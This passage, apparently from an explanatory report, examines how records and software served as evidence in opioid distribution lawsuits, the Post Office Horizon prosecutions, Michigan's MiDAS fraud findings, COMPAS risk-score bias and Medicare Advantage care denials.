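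The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 led to much more detailed records. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors that handle controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Manufacturers and distributors may sell these drugs only to other registrants, and they report their opioid transactions to a DEA database, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). Each entry lists the seller, buyer, date, product and quantity, so an analyst can add up how many oxycodone pills any pharmacy in the country bought in a given month, and from whom.

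ARCOS records shipments only as far as the pharmacy. It does not show which doctor wrote a prescription, which patient filled it, or whether the patient took the pills or sold them. For most of the epidemic, distributors also could not use ARCOS to check whether a pharmacy was buying from their competitors. Congress gave companies access to anonymized ARCOS data in 2018 to help them identify suspicious orders, according to a court order from the West Virginia Judiciary (2022).

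The public had even less access. By then, thousands of local governments and others had sued opioid companies, and the federal judge in Ohio who oversaw the cases had the DEA give the claimants' lawyers its data for 2006 to 2014 under a protective order. The Washington Post and HD Media, which owns Huntington's newspaper, requested the data from two Ohio counties under a public-records law. The DEA objected that release could harm its investigations, and the companies said it would reveal commercial secrets. In June 2019, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the judge had no good reason for a blanket ban on disclosure. The next month, the Post published the data for 2006 to 2012, a period in which companies distributed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills.

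Counts of the opioid pills shipped to Cabell County, West Virginia, differ even though the shipment database is complete. The local governments said that distributors sent about 81 million pills there between 2006 and 2014, while the trial judge put the number at about 51 million, according to WV MetroNews' *Federal judge sides with drug wholesalers in municipality led lawsuit* (2022). BNN Bloomberg's *Opioid distributors win case alleging they fueled drug abuse* gives a third figure, more than 127 million. The total depends on which sellers, buyers and drugs are included. The judge's figure covers what three distributors shipped to retail pharmacies, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Even that figure comes to at least 57 pills per resident per year, since the county has fewer than 100,000 people.

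### Suspicious orders

Distributors must also run a system for identifying suspicious orders, according to *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025), an appeals court opinion. The regulations describe these as orders of unusual size or frequency, or orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. Distributors must report them to the DEA, which clarified in 2007 that distributors must not ship them either.

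The DEA did not say how large an order had to be to count as unusual, so the distributors set their own monthly thresholds for each pharmacy. AmerisourceBergen used three times a pharmacy's average monthly order over the previous four months. A pharmacy that averaged 10,000 pills a month could buy 30,000 before its order triggered a review. If its orders then rose to 25,000 and stayed there for four months, its threshold would rise to 75,000. McKesson also used a multiple of each pharmacy's own past purchases. Cardinal Health grouped pharmacies by size and multiplied each group's average by four. A single pharmacy would find it harder to raise that limit, but the limit would still rise if every pharmacy in the group ordered more.

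Employees reviewed each order above the threshold and decided whether to report it as suspicious. So although the law required the reports, the companies' own formulas and judgments largely determined how many there were. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders above the threshold from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 (about 2%). The company may have investigated the other 759 and found good explanations, or it may have let them through without much thought. The reviewers' notes on each order would be the best way to find out.

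Internal documents suggest that some employees wanted to limit the number of orders reported to the DEA. In one email, an AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were close to their limits and offered to let them request an increase, to prevent "a bunch of orders" from going to the DEA. The company adjusted another pharmacy's limit because opioids were the pharmacy's "primary business", and the DEA cut off that pharmacy's opioid purchases less than a year later. Some McKesson employees described limit increases as "almost automatic", but others at McKesson and Cardinal testified that they investigated requests before granting them. The DEA had not objected to the design of any of the three companies' systems when the companies presented them.

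Many opioid companies' files are now public. UCSF, which runs the tobacco archive, opened the Opioid Industry Documents Archive with Johns Hopkins University in 2021. It includes documents from the consulting firm McKinsey, which advised Purdue Pharma, maker of the opioid OxyContin, on how to increase sales. In a 2017 presentation, McKinsey's consultants considered having Purdue pay rebates to companies whose customers overdosed on its pills. Martin Elling, a senior partner at McKinsey, later deleted Purdue files and pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice in 2025.

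These documents provide evidence of what people knew or intended, which ARCOS does not. The McKinsey presentation is strong evidence that its consultants expected overdoses. But neither the presentation nor ARCOS can establish whether a distributor should have stopped a particular order from a pharmacy in Huntington.

### The Huntington trial

Huntington and Cabell County sued AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal and McKesson in 2017 for creating a *public nuisance*, which West Virginia courts define as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. The city and county wanted $2.5 billion for a 15-year program of prevention and treatment. Both sides agreed to let Judge David Faber decide the case without a jury, according to My Buckhannon.

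Seventy witnesses, including an expert on ARCOS data, testified in *City of Huntington v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation* (2022), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia. Nobody seriously disputed the harm. The county's rate of fatal overdoses rose from 16.6 per 100,000 people in 2001 to 213.9 in 2017. About 8,200 people there had opioid use disorder in 2018, and the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes attributed roughly 7,100 of those cases directly or indirectly to prescription opioids. Her estimate connects the harm to the drugs, but the local governments also had to connect it to wrongdoing by the distributors.

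Faber found that they had not. In July 2022 he wrote that there was "nothing unreasonable about distributing controlled substances to fulfill legally written prescriptions". In his view, doctors acting in good faith under the medical standards of the time had determined the volume, and the distributors had not helped change those standards. He also held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the sale of drugs. Even if it did, he thought the harm was too remote from the distributors, because doctors had overprescribed, pharmacists had filled the prescriptions and other people had diverted the pills to illegal use.

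To prove causation, the claimants needed to compare what happened with what would have happened if the distributors had monitored orders properly. James Rafalski, a former DEA investigator, proposed six alternative formulas for identifying the orders they should have stopped. Anyone with the shipment data could count the orders each formula flagged, but the data could not establish which formula, if any, was right. Faber found none of them convincing. The claimants also had to address the possibility that a pharmacy refused by one distributor would have bought the same pills from another.

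The claimants used prescribing data to make a more specific argument. In Cabell County, the top 1% of prescribers accounted for more than 40% of opioid pills in a given year. Two doctors, Deleno Webb and Philip Fisher, together prescribed more than 24 million over about two decades, and both eventually lost their licenses. A data analyst testified that the distributors could have identified such doctors from pharmacy data they had access to. One pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list of frequent prescribers of "troublesome" drugs that included both names.

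### The appeal and the second ruling

In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated Faber's judgment. Writing for three judges, Keenan held that distributing opioids can be a public nuisance in West Virginia. She also found that Faber had misread the distributors' duties. He had required them only to avoid pharmacies that were in effect part of the illegal market, a standard that does not appear in the Controlled Substances Act or its regulations. He had relied largely on employees' testimony about how the monitoring systems worked and had not addressed much of the documentary evidence about rising thresholds. Keenan acknowledged that no DEA regulation explicitly prohibited raising a threshold, but said that doing so let distributors avoid reports they would otherwise have had to make.

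The appeals court told Faber to decide the case again under the correct standard, without itself finding the distributors liable. In November 2026 he ruled for the distributors a second time, in a 243-page opinion. He wrote that the claimants' theory was essentially that the volume of opioids "was in and of itself unreasonable" (quoted in Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*). He found no competent evidence that illegal prescribing had driven that volume, and noted that distributors received bulk orders and did not see individual prescriptions. The local governments plan to appeal again (Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*).

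The appeals court had cited undisputed evidence that distributors could get information about the heaviest prescribers, which weakens Faber's point about bulk orders. His point about the total is stronger. If most doctors prescribed in good faith, most of the pills would probably have arrived even with excellent monitoring, and a count of all shipments cannot isolate the ones that monitoring would have prevented. A claim limited to the pharmacies that filled Webb's and Fisher's prescriptions might have been easier to prove, but it would have accounted for much less of the harm.

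### Verdicts and settlements elsewhere

Other courts reached different results with similar evidence. In the fall of 2024, a Baltimore jury found McKesson and AmerisourceBergen liable for nuisance under Maryland law and awarded the city $266 million. The judge had reserved for himself the decision on money to abate the nuisance (Baltimore City Circuit Court, 2025). In August 2025 he refused to award any, and told the city to accept about $52 million in damages or face a new trial on the amount.

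Two Ohio counties sued pharmacy chains over opioid prescriptions that the chains could not deny having seen. A jury found CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable in 2021, and a judge ordered them to pay $650 million. But in 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute barred nuisance claims of this kind, so the counties lost their award regardless of how strong their evidence was.

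The distributors have paid far more in settlements than in verdicts. The three companies that won in Huntington agreed to a national settlement of up to $21 billion, which communities in West Virginia declined to join (Carrier Management, 2025). In June 2022, a panel of state judges handling other West Virginia communities' lawsuits ruled that distributors must hold a suspicious order until they have investigated it (West Virginia Judiciary, 2022). Judge Faber ruled for the companies in the Huntington case less than a month later, but that August they agreed to pay the other communities $400 million.

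A settlement is poor evidence of what a company did. A distributor facing thousands of lawsuits may pay to avoid the risk of a few enormous verdicts, even if it expects to win most of the cases. The national settlement did, however, require the three distributors to pool their shipment data in an independent clearinghouse, so that each can consider what a pharmacy buys from the others when deciding whether an order is suspicious.

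## When the organization's records were themselves wrong: the Post Office and Michigan cases, 1999 to 2026

The two sides in the opioid trials disputed which shipments to count and what they proved, but not whether they had happened. The British Post Office and the state of Michigan relied on records that were themselves wrong. The Post Office prosecuted people over money that its accounting system wrongly showed as missing, and Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, often on the basis of a faulty calculation. Both systems followed rules that programmers had written, which should make errors easier to trace than in a machine-learning model. Even so, the Post Office's branch operators needed almost 20 years to prove that its system had errors.

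### Horizon and the monthly balance

Self-employed operators called sub-postmasters run many of the Post Office's branches. In late 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a till and accounting system now run by the technology company Fujitsu. Every four or five weeks, each sub-postmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and entered the totals. Horizon compared those totals with the amounts that should have been there according to its own records of sales, payments and deliveries.

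*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court ruling that discredited the system, describes what happened when a branch's cash came up short. The operator had to make up a shortfall under £150 but could ask to pay a larger one over time. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, which its chief architect said was deliberate, and a branch could not trade in the next period until the operator completed the balance. Operators could call a helpline to complain, but Horizon did not record the complaint. The accounts therefore showed operators accepting shortfalls that they could not dispute in the system.

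The Post Office often treated a shortfall as evidence of theft or false accounting, and it could prosecute people without going through the police or state prosecutors. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. Courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people, including those in cases brought by other bodies.

### The presumption that computers work

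English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed it in 1999, the year the Post Office began installing Horizon.

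The presumption saves courts from hearing evidence about every till and telephone, and the prosecution still has to prove guilt. But a defendant who blamed Horizon first had to produce some evidence of a fault. Operators could see that money appeared to be missing, but often couldn't tell why. They could print their own transaction logs, but only for the previous 42 days (later 60), and these did not show activity in Horizon's central systems. The evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's error records. The barrister Paul Marshall (2020) argues in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* that the Post Office's failure to disclose those records left defendants with no means of rebutting the presumption.

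### How £8,000 became £32,000

The Dalmellington bug, named after the branch where it came to light, shows how Horizon could create a shortfall. Some operators run a main branch and a part-time "outreach" branch, perhaps in a van or a village hall, and move cash between them. In October 2015 the operator at Dalmellington tried to transfer £8,000 to an outreach branch.

Horizon used small programs called scripts to handle tasks such as logging in and out. The automatic logout script failed to close an earlier script, which stayed on a list of unfinished tasks. When the operator logged back in, the screen for recording a cash delivery was still open and the Enter key still worked. Each time the operator pressed Enter, the software checked the list, found an unfinished task and recorded the delivery again. After three extra presses, Horizon had recorded the £8,000 delivery four times, for a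 total of £32,000, so its records overstated the cash by £24,000.

In the accounts, it looked as if the operator had entered the same delivery four times. The Post Office's barrister pointed out at trial that an outsider could not distinguish the bug from human error. Judge Peter Fraser thought this helped the operators' case, because the Post Office could easily have blamed them for a software fault.

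Fujitsu later found 112 possible occurrences since 2010. In 108 of them, the operator or the Post Office had corrected the accounts at the time, and Fraser found no evidence that any operator ended up paying for this bug. The bug therefore does not explain any known conviction. But for five years, staff corrected the figures case by case without either company recognizing that software was causing the errors.

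### The Known Error Log

In 2016 a group of operators that grew to 555 sued the Post Office in *Bates v Post Office*. They asked for Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a database of faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office's solicitors replied that these documents were not relevant, "if they exist". They later accepted that the log existed but still called it irrelevant, and in 2017 the Post Office added that the log belonged to Fujitsu and was outside its control. The Post Office's barrister told the court that the log covered things like a printer that needed a kick.

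The Post Office was the deployer and Fujitsu the provider, so a company that buys an AI system could make the same argument about control. That argument failed here because the contract entitled the Post Office to Fujitsu's records for use in legal disputes. The Post Office had also described the log incorrectly, repeating Fujitsu's description without knowing what the log contained.

As a compromise, the Post Office agreed to let the two sides' computer experts inspect the log. Jason Coyne, the operators' expert, read it at Fujitsu's premises and found references to a second set of records, called PEAKs, in which support staff tracked individual incidents. The Post Office disclosed more than 218,000 of these in September 2018. In a February 2006 email about a different bug, a Fujitsu employee wrote that the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". As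 far as Fraser could tell, nobody had told the operators about the problem.

The experts compiled a table of 29 suspected bugs, and by the end of the trial the Post Office accepted that 21 were real. Fraser found evidence that 22 had affected branch accounts, including cases where the Post Office later corrected the figures. The Post Office objected to counting the corrected cases, but a correction depended on somebody noticing the error, and corrections could be wrong. The Post Office found that it had wrongly issued 23% of the corrections involving the bank Santander that operators disputed. It had no comprehensive figures for other disputes.

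### Why nobody could calculate an error rate

The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, used statistics to estimate how likely it was that bugs had caused the operators' losses, and concluded that they had not. Fraser gave the estimate no weight because it rested on invalid assumptions. Coyne's team instead read about 7,500 error records, almost ten times as many as Worden, and traced particular incidents. This was a good way to show that bugs existed and what they could do, but it could not show how often they caused shortfalls. Fujitsu had never counted how many reported problems turned out to be bugs.

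Support staff assigned a closure code to each incident when they finished with it. A senior Fujitsu employee added up these codes for the court, but the judge, Fraser, rejected the totals because the codes were unreliable. The staff's written notes were better evidence than the totals, because in some records staff had written that the user could not be at fault and then closed the incident with a misleading code.

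Lottery terminals ran on a separate computer system, and until 2012 their sales data did not pass automatically into Horizon. The Post Office's corrections for the lottery fell from £22.8 million in 2007 to £4.5 million in 2011, then to less than £1 million in 2012, when it automated the process. Fraser took this as a sign that the problem had been Horizon's design and not careless operators. But most of the decline came before automation, so it must have had another cause.

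### Checking the balance

A balance in Horizon is a figure the system calculated. To check it, an investigator needs the entries that went into it, and preferably a separate source such as bank records or a cash count. Fujitsu kept the entries, including operators' keystrokes, in an audit store designed to prevent later changes. But when the Post Office challenged operators, it generally relied on management data from other systems, including one called Credence.

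In October 2012 a customer at the Lepton branch paid a £76.09 telephone bill. Credence recorded that the branch's operator had reversed the payment, so the Post Office charged the operator for it. He paid but denied making the reversal, and hired a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, then checked the audit data and found that the operator had not made the reversal. The error would probably never have come to light if the operator had not hired an accountant, which few people would do over £76.09.

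The Post Office argued that it could not consult the audit store every time it corrected a branch's accounts. Fraser agreed, because the Post Office issued more than 100,000 corrections a year, but he saw no good reason for failing to consult the store in a serious dispute, and certainly none in a prosecution. Fujitsu charged for requests above an annual allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the cost discouraged staff from making them.

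Even the audit data could contain a wrong figure. Another bug caused Horizon to reuse data from the previous year when it calculated a branch's balance, which left one branch with a false loss of £9,799.88. The audit trail recorded the incorrect amount because that was what Horizon had shown the operator. But it also contained the individual transactions, so an investigator could add them to the previous balance to get the correct figure.

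That method works only if the transactions are genuine. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, testified that staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely without the operator's knowledge. Fujitsu's witnesses denied this, then admitted it shortly before the trial. In the version of Horizon used until 2010, such an entry could look as if the operator had made it.

Nobody could establish how often this happened. Fujitsu had no logs of what its most privileged users did before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs recorded only when those users signed on and off. Coyne found that staff used one especially powerful type of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, roughly once every working day. Many of those uses may have been routine maintenance, but the logs lacked the detail to show what had changed. A tamper-evident log, in which any later alteration leaves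 a trace, would have made the question much easier to answer.

### Overturning the convictions

In December 2019 Fraser ruled that there was a material risk that Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts between 2000 and 2017. He did not decide whether it had caused any particular operator's loss. Later trials would have decided that, but the two sides settled before those trials took place.

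The criminal appeals did not require proof that a bug had affected each person's accounts either. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the former operators argued before the Court of Appeal that the reliability of Horizon's data had been essential to their prosecutions, so they could not have had a fair trial, and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. The court quashed 39 of the 42 convictions on both grounds, according to Guildhall Chambers. It upheld the other three because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, without requiring anyone to prove anything about their accounts.

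The presumption that helped produce the convictions has been harder to remove. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in January 2025. According to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, the government worried that trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, and it suggested that the law might treat text messages differently from evidence that software generates. That distinction makes sense because a dispute about a text message is usually about who sent it, whereas a Horizon balance comes from a calculation that may be wrong. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both the presumption and the old section 69 were out of date.

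In September 2026 the ministry's website still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no outcome, and the presumption appears to remain in force. The government is separately working on how prosecutors disclose digital evidence, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review* (2026). Convictions based on Capture, an older Post Office accounting program, were still in dispute in June 2026, according to *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026).

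### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and impose penalties. In many cases no employee reviewed the finding. The state charged penalties of four times the disputed amount, the highest in the country, and collected them by taking wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology. In August 2015 the agency stopped using the system to decide fraud cases without employee review.

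One common error came from how the agency used wage records. Employers reported a worker's total pay for the quarter, and the agency spread it evenly across the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other seven, truthfully reporting no wages. The calculation would show her earning $500 in every week, so she would appear to have lied.

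The total of $6,500 was correct, and anyone who repeated the division would get $500. The dispute was over when she had earned the money, which the quarterly record did not show. Checking the accusation required a weekly breakdown from the employer. Transferring old data into MiDAS may have caused other errors. Officials would neither confirm nor deny this, but Government Technology found signs of it in appeal decisions and internal records.

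### The state's re-review

The first review, in 2016, covered 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency began with cases the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases in all, and that Michigan congressman Sander Levin called for a review of every one.

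In 2017 the agency moved on to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were reluctant to do so. In some of these cases, therefore, the agency could not support its accusation but had not established that the person was innocent.

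The agency published its final results in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It had reviewed all 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 cases, or 70%. Applying the 93% rate from the first review to every case would have given more than 58,000 reversals.

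Most of the reversed cases counted as "wrong" in these figures were wrong about intent. The agency found that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud, so they may still have owed money, though not a fraud penalty. The agency was also reviewing its own work and had reasons to play down its errors. That makes its admission of so many more credible, although an outside reviewer might have found others.

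The agency later abandoned 44% of the findings that involved an investigator, compared with 85% of the rest. The gap suggests that human review helped, but it does not measure how much, because the cases sent to investigators may have differed from the others.

The review also checked decisions that nobody had contested, which the Lokken estate's case against UnitedHealth lacks. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases, or about 7%. The agency reversed 70% of the cases that people had not appealed, which we would not expect if most of those people had been guilty. This is good evidence against treating a low appeal rate as a sign that decisions are accurate, though it does not establish UnitedHealth's error rate.

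### Refunds and lawsuits

WKAR (2017) reported that the state said it would refund $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before. Claimants also wanted compensation for the harm the accusations had caused. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

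An earlier federal lawsuit had led the agency to change its procedures. Under a settlement described in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to keep delaying collection while a person appeals a fraud finding. It must also get wage records from employers showing which week the worker earned the money.

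## Company and court databases tested for bias and wrongful denials, 2016 to 2026

A prediction is harder to check than a Horizon balance, which an investigator could verify by redoing the sum. If software rates a defendant as likely to reoffend and he doesn't, the rating may still have been reasonable, because some people at high risk never reoffend. Testing such software for bias requires many of its predictions, a record of what happened in each case, and a way to compare the errors between groups.

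### Risk scores in Broward County

Officials in Broward County, Florida, used a program called COMPAS to score people who had been arrested from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges could consult the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, did not publish the program's formula. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 through a public-records request, then matched them to records of later arrests. Its journalists could therefore test the program without knowing how it worked.

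ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in 2016, begins with two people accused of petty theft. COMPAS rated Brisha Borden, who is Black, as high risk and Vernon Prater, who is white, as low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. Any imperfect predictor will produce some pairs like this, so the stronger evidence was the false positive rate, here the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. It was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

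Northpointe replied, using the same data, that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. People whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk were about equally likely to be arrested again, whatever their race. The table gives ProPublica's counts from a file of 7,214 defendants that Downey reanalyzes in *Predicting Crime*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high risk | 2,174 | 854 |
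| Of these, arrested again | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |
| Not arrested again | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated medium or high risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |

ProPublica and Northpointe both did their arithmetic correctly, but they used different denominators. Of the Black defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 805 had no new arrest. ProPublica divided that number by all Black defendants without a new arrest, while Northpointe divided it by all Black defendants rated medium or high risk. Northpointe's method gives an error rate of 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so on that measure COMPAS was slightly harder on white defendants.

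The two measures diverge because police arrested 51% of the Black defendants again and 39% of the white defendants. Suppose Northpointe adjusted COMPAS so that, in each group, it flagged 63% of the people who would be arrested again and 60% of its flags were correct. It would correctly flag about 1,198 Black defendants and wrongly flag about 798, or 44% of those with no new arrest. It would wrongly flag about 406 white defendants, or 27% of those with no new arrest. In 2016 and 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova and a separate team led by Jon Kleinberg proved more generally that when arrest rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no adjustment can make all of these measures equal at once.

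Broward's records were enough to calculate the rates, but they could not show which rate should be equal for Black and white defendants. More data would only make the rates more precise. A judge has good reason to want a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the chance of being wrongly flagged, which was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

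The outcome data also missed crimes that did not lead to an arrest, a weakness that affects Northpointe's argument in particular. If police in Broward arrested Black people more readily for the same conduct, then a Black defendant with a high score was less likely to have committed a new crime than a white defendant with the same score, even if the scores predicted arrests equally well for both groups. Arrest records alone cannot show how large this effect was.

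ProPublica mistakenly left out people it had not been able to follow for two years, unless they had already been arrested again, so its file contained too large a share of people who were arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year rearrest rate at 36.2% after a correction, compared with 45.1% in the original file. The 63% and 59% in the table are therefore too high. The false positive rates hardly change, because they are calculated only among people with no new arrest.

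### A hospital's costs and its patients' illnesses

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a study of software used by a large American hospital. The hospital used it to choose patients for a program that offered additional nursing and easier access to appointments. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the next year from their insurance claims for the past year, without using their race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

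The researchers had risk scores, insurance claims and medical records for the same people, a combination that outsiders rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, comparing Black and white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse results on several clinical measures, such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

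The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so the company would have found nothing wrong if it had checked only those predictions. But among equally sick patients, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year, partly because they had less access to care. Ranking patients by expected cost therefore tends to place Black patients below equally sick white patients.

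The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software's maker reproduced the main finding in its own records of about 3.7 million patients, so the bias is unlikely to be specific to one hospital. In those records, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the software to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%.

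The hospital's records supported a firmer conclusion than Broward's because the hospital had already defined the program's purpose. The program was meant for people with the greatest health needs, so a ranking that passed over sicker patients failed by the hospital's own standard. The study did not establish that any particular patient became sicker for lack of the extra help, because that would have required knowing how much the program improved participants' health.

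### Denial rates at three insurers

Nobody outside the insurers could run a comparable study of care denials, because the government did not collect denial rates for each type of care. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began asking for these rates in May 2023. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage.

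*Prior authorization* is an insurer's approval of care before it begins. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all such requests barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, while its denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. The public could see only the overall rate, which hardly reflected this increase because post-acute care makes up only a small part of all requests.

CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the number of requests it required patients to submit grew by 57.5% while its enrollment grew by about 40%, so the number of denials rose. The rate alone would not have shown this to an outsider, just as UnitedHealthcare's overall rate would not have shown the increase in its post-acute denials.

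The subcommittee's figures are weaker evidence about the cause. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for admission to skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. But its denial rates also rose for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, where the company says naviHealth does not use nH Predict, so something else must have contributed. The steeper rise at skilled nursing facilities is still consistent with the software making some difference. An insurer can also raise its denial rate by instructing its staff differently. At Humana, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that emphasized how expensive those hospitals were. The subcommittee did not find out how much Humana used automation in its denials.

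UnitedHealthcare's internal minutes provide more direct evidence about a different tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that a person had to review. Early tests in 2021 produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, the rate rose because the tool found evidence against approval that earlier reviewers had missed. That may be true, since a tool that finds relevant facts in a long medical file will sometimes find reasons to deny the request. The tool may also have led reviewers to look for such reasons. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to reread the requests that staff denied with the tool but would have approved without it.

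In another document, a January 2022 presentation, a naviHealth coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that if this meant the software decided on admissions, the document was wrong. This is possible, because the subcommittee could not establish who wrote the notes or for whom. Logs for actual patients would be better evidence than the slide or the company's response.

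### Working out the 90% error rate

The 90% error rate that Lokken's estate alleges is really the share of appeals that patients won. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) gives even this figure only "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs think it is true but lack direct proof.

The earlier example had 100,000 denials, 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The company's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% (180 errors), if all 99,800 denials that nobody appealed were correct, to 99.98% (99,980 errors), if all of them were wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range, which assumes that every appeal reached the right result.

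The assumption that patients appeal 0.2% of denials is also doubtful. The complaint took it from a study of plans sold in 2021 on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. KFF, the health-policy organization that published that study, separately found that Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 10% of denied prior authorization requests in 2022 and won at least partly in 83% of those appeals. With those figures, the error rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 98%. The higher appeal rate raises the minimum considerably but barely changes the maximum.

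A better estimate requires examining denials that nobody appealed, as Michigan's unemployment agency did with its fraud findings. The federal health department's inspector general did this for a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019. According to the Senate subcommittee, the inspector general found that insurers should have approved 13% of them, which would amount to 84,812 wrongly denied requests over the year. That rate is far below 90%, but the sample covered many insurers and many kinds of care. The inspector general found that post-acute care was among the types of care most likely to be wrongly denied, so the rate for rehabilitation could be much higher.

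An insurer may also be able to lower its reversal rate without becoming more accurate. In December 2022 emails, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal and to "take action earlier". One of them described the goal as making the correct decision early enough to avoid an appeal. If the company corrected only the denials it expected patients to contest, it would lose fewer appeals, but patients too ill or confused to appeal would be no better off. The emails do not show that it adopted such a system.

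### UnitedHealth's reply

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in September 2026, UnitedHealth Group denies the 90% figure. It also denies that patients win more than 80% of appeals against its own prior authorization denials, and suggests that the plaintiffs are using figures for the whole market. It does not give its own rate, and a defendant does not have to at this stage.

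UnitedHealth Group mainly argues that nH Predict does not deny care, so a count of wrong denials does not measure the software's errors. The company's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but not refuse it. They send doubtful cases to about 122 physician medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the software's projections to plan discharges and to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care.

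By this account, the software can still affect who loses coverage, because a patient who is reviewed sooner could be denied sooner. The subcommittee described one patient for whom nH Predict appears to have projected a stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. One match could be a coincidence, but comparing projected and actual end dates for every patient would show whether such matches were common. Some would occur simply because coordinators schedule reviews around the projections.

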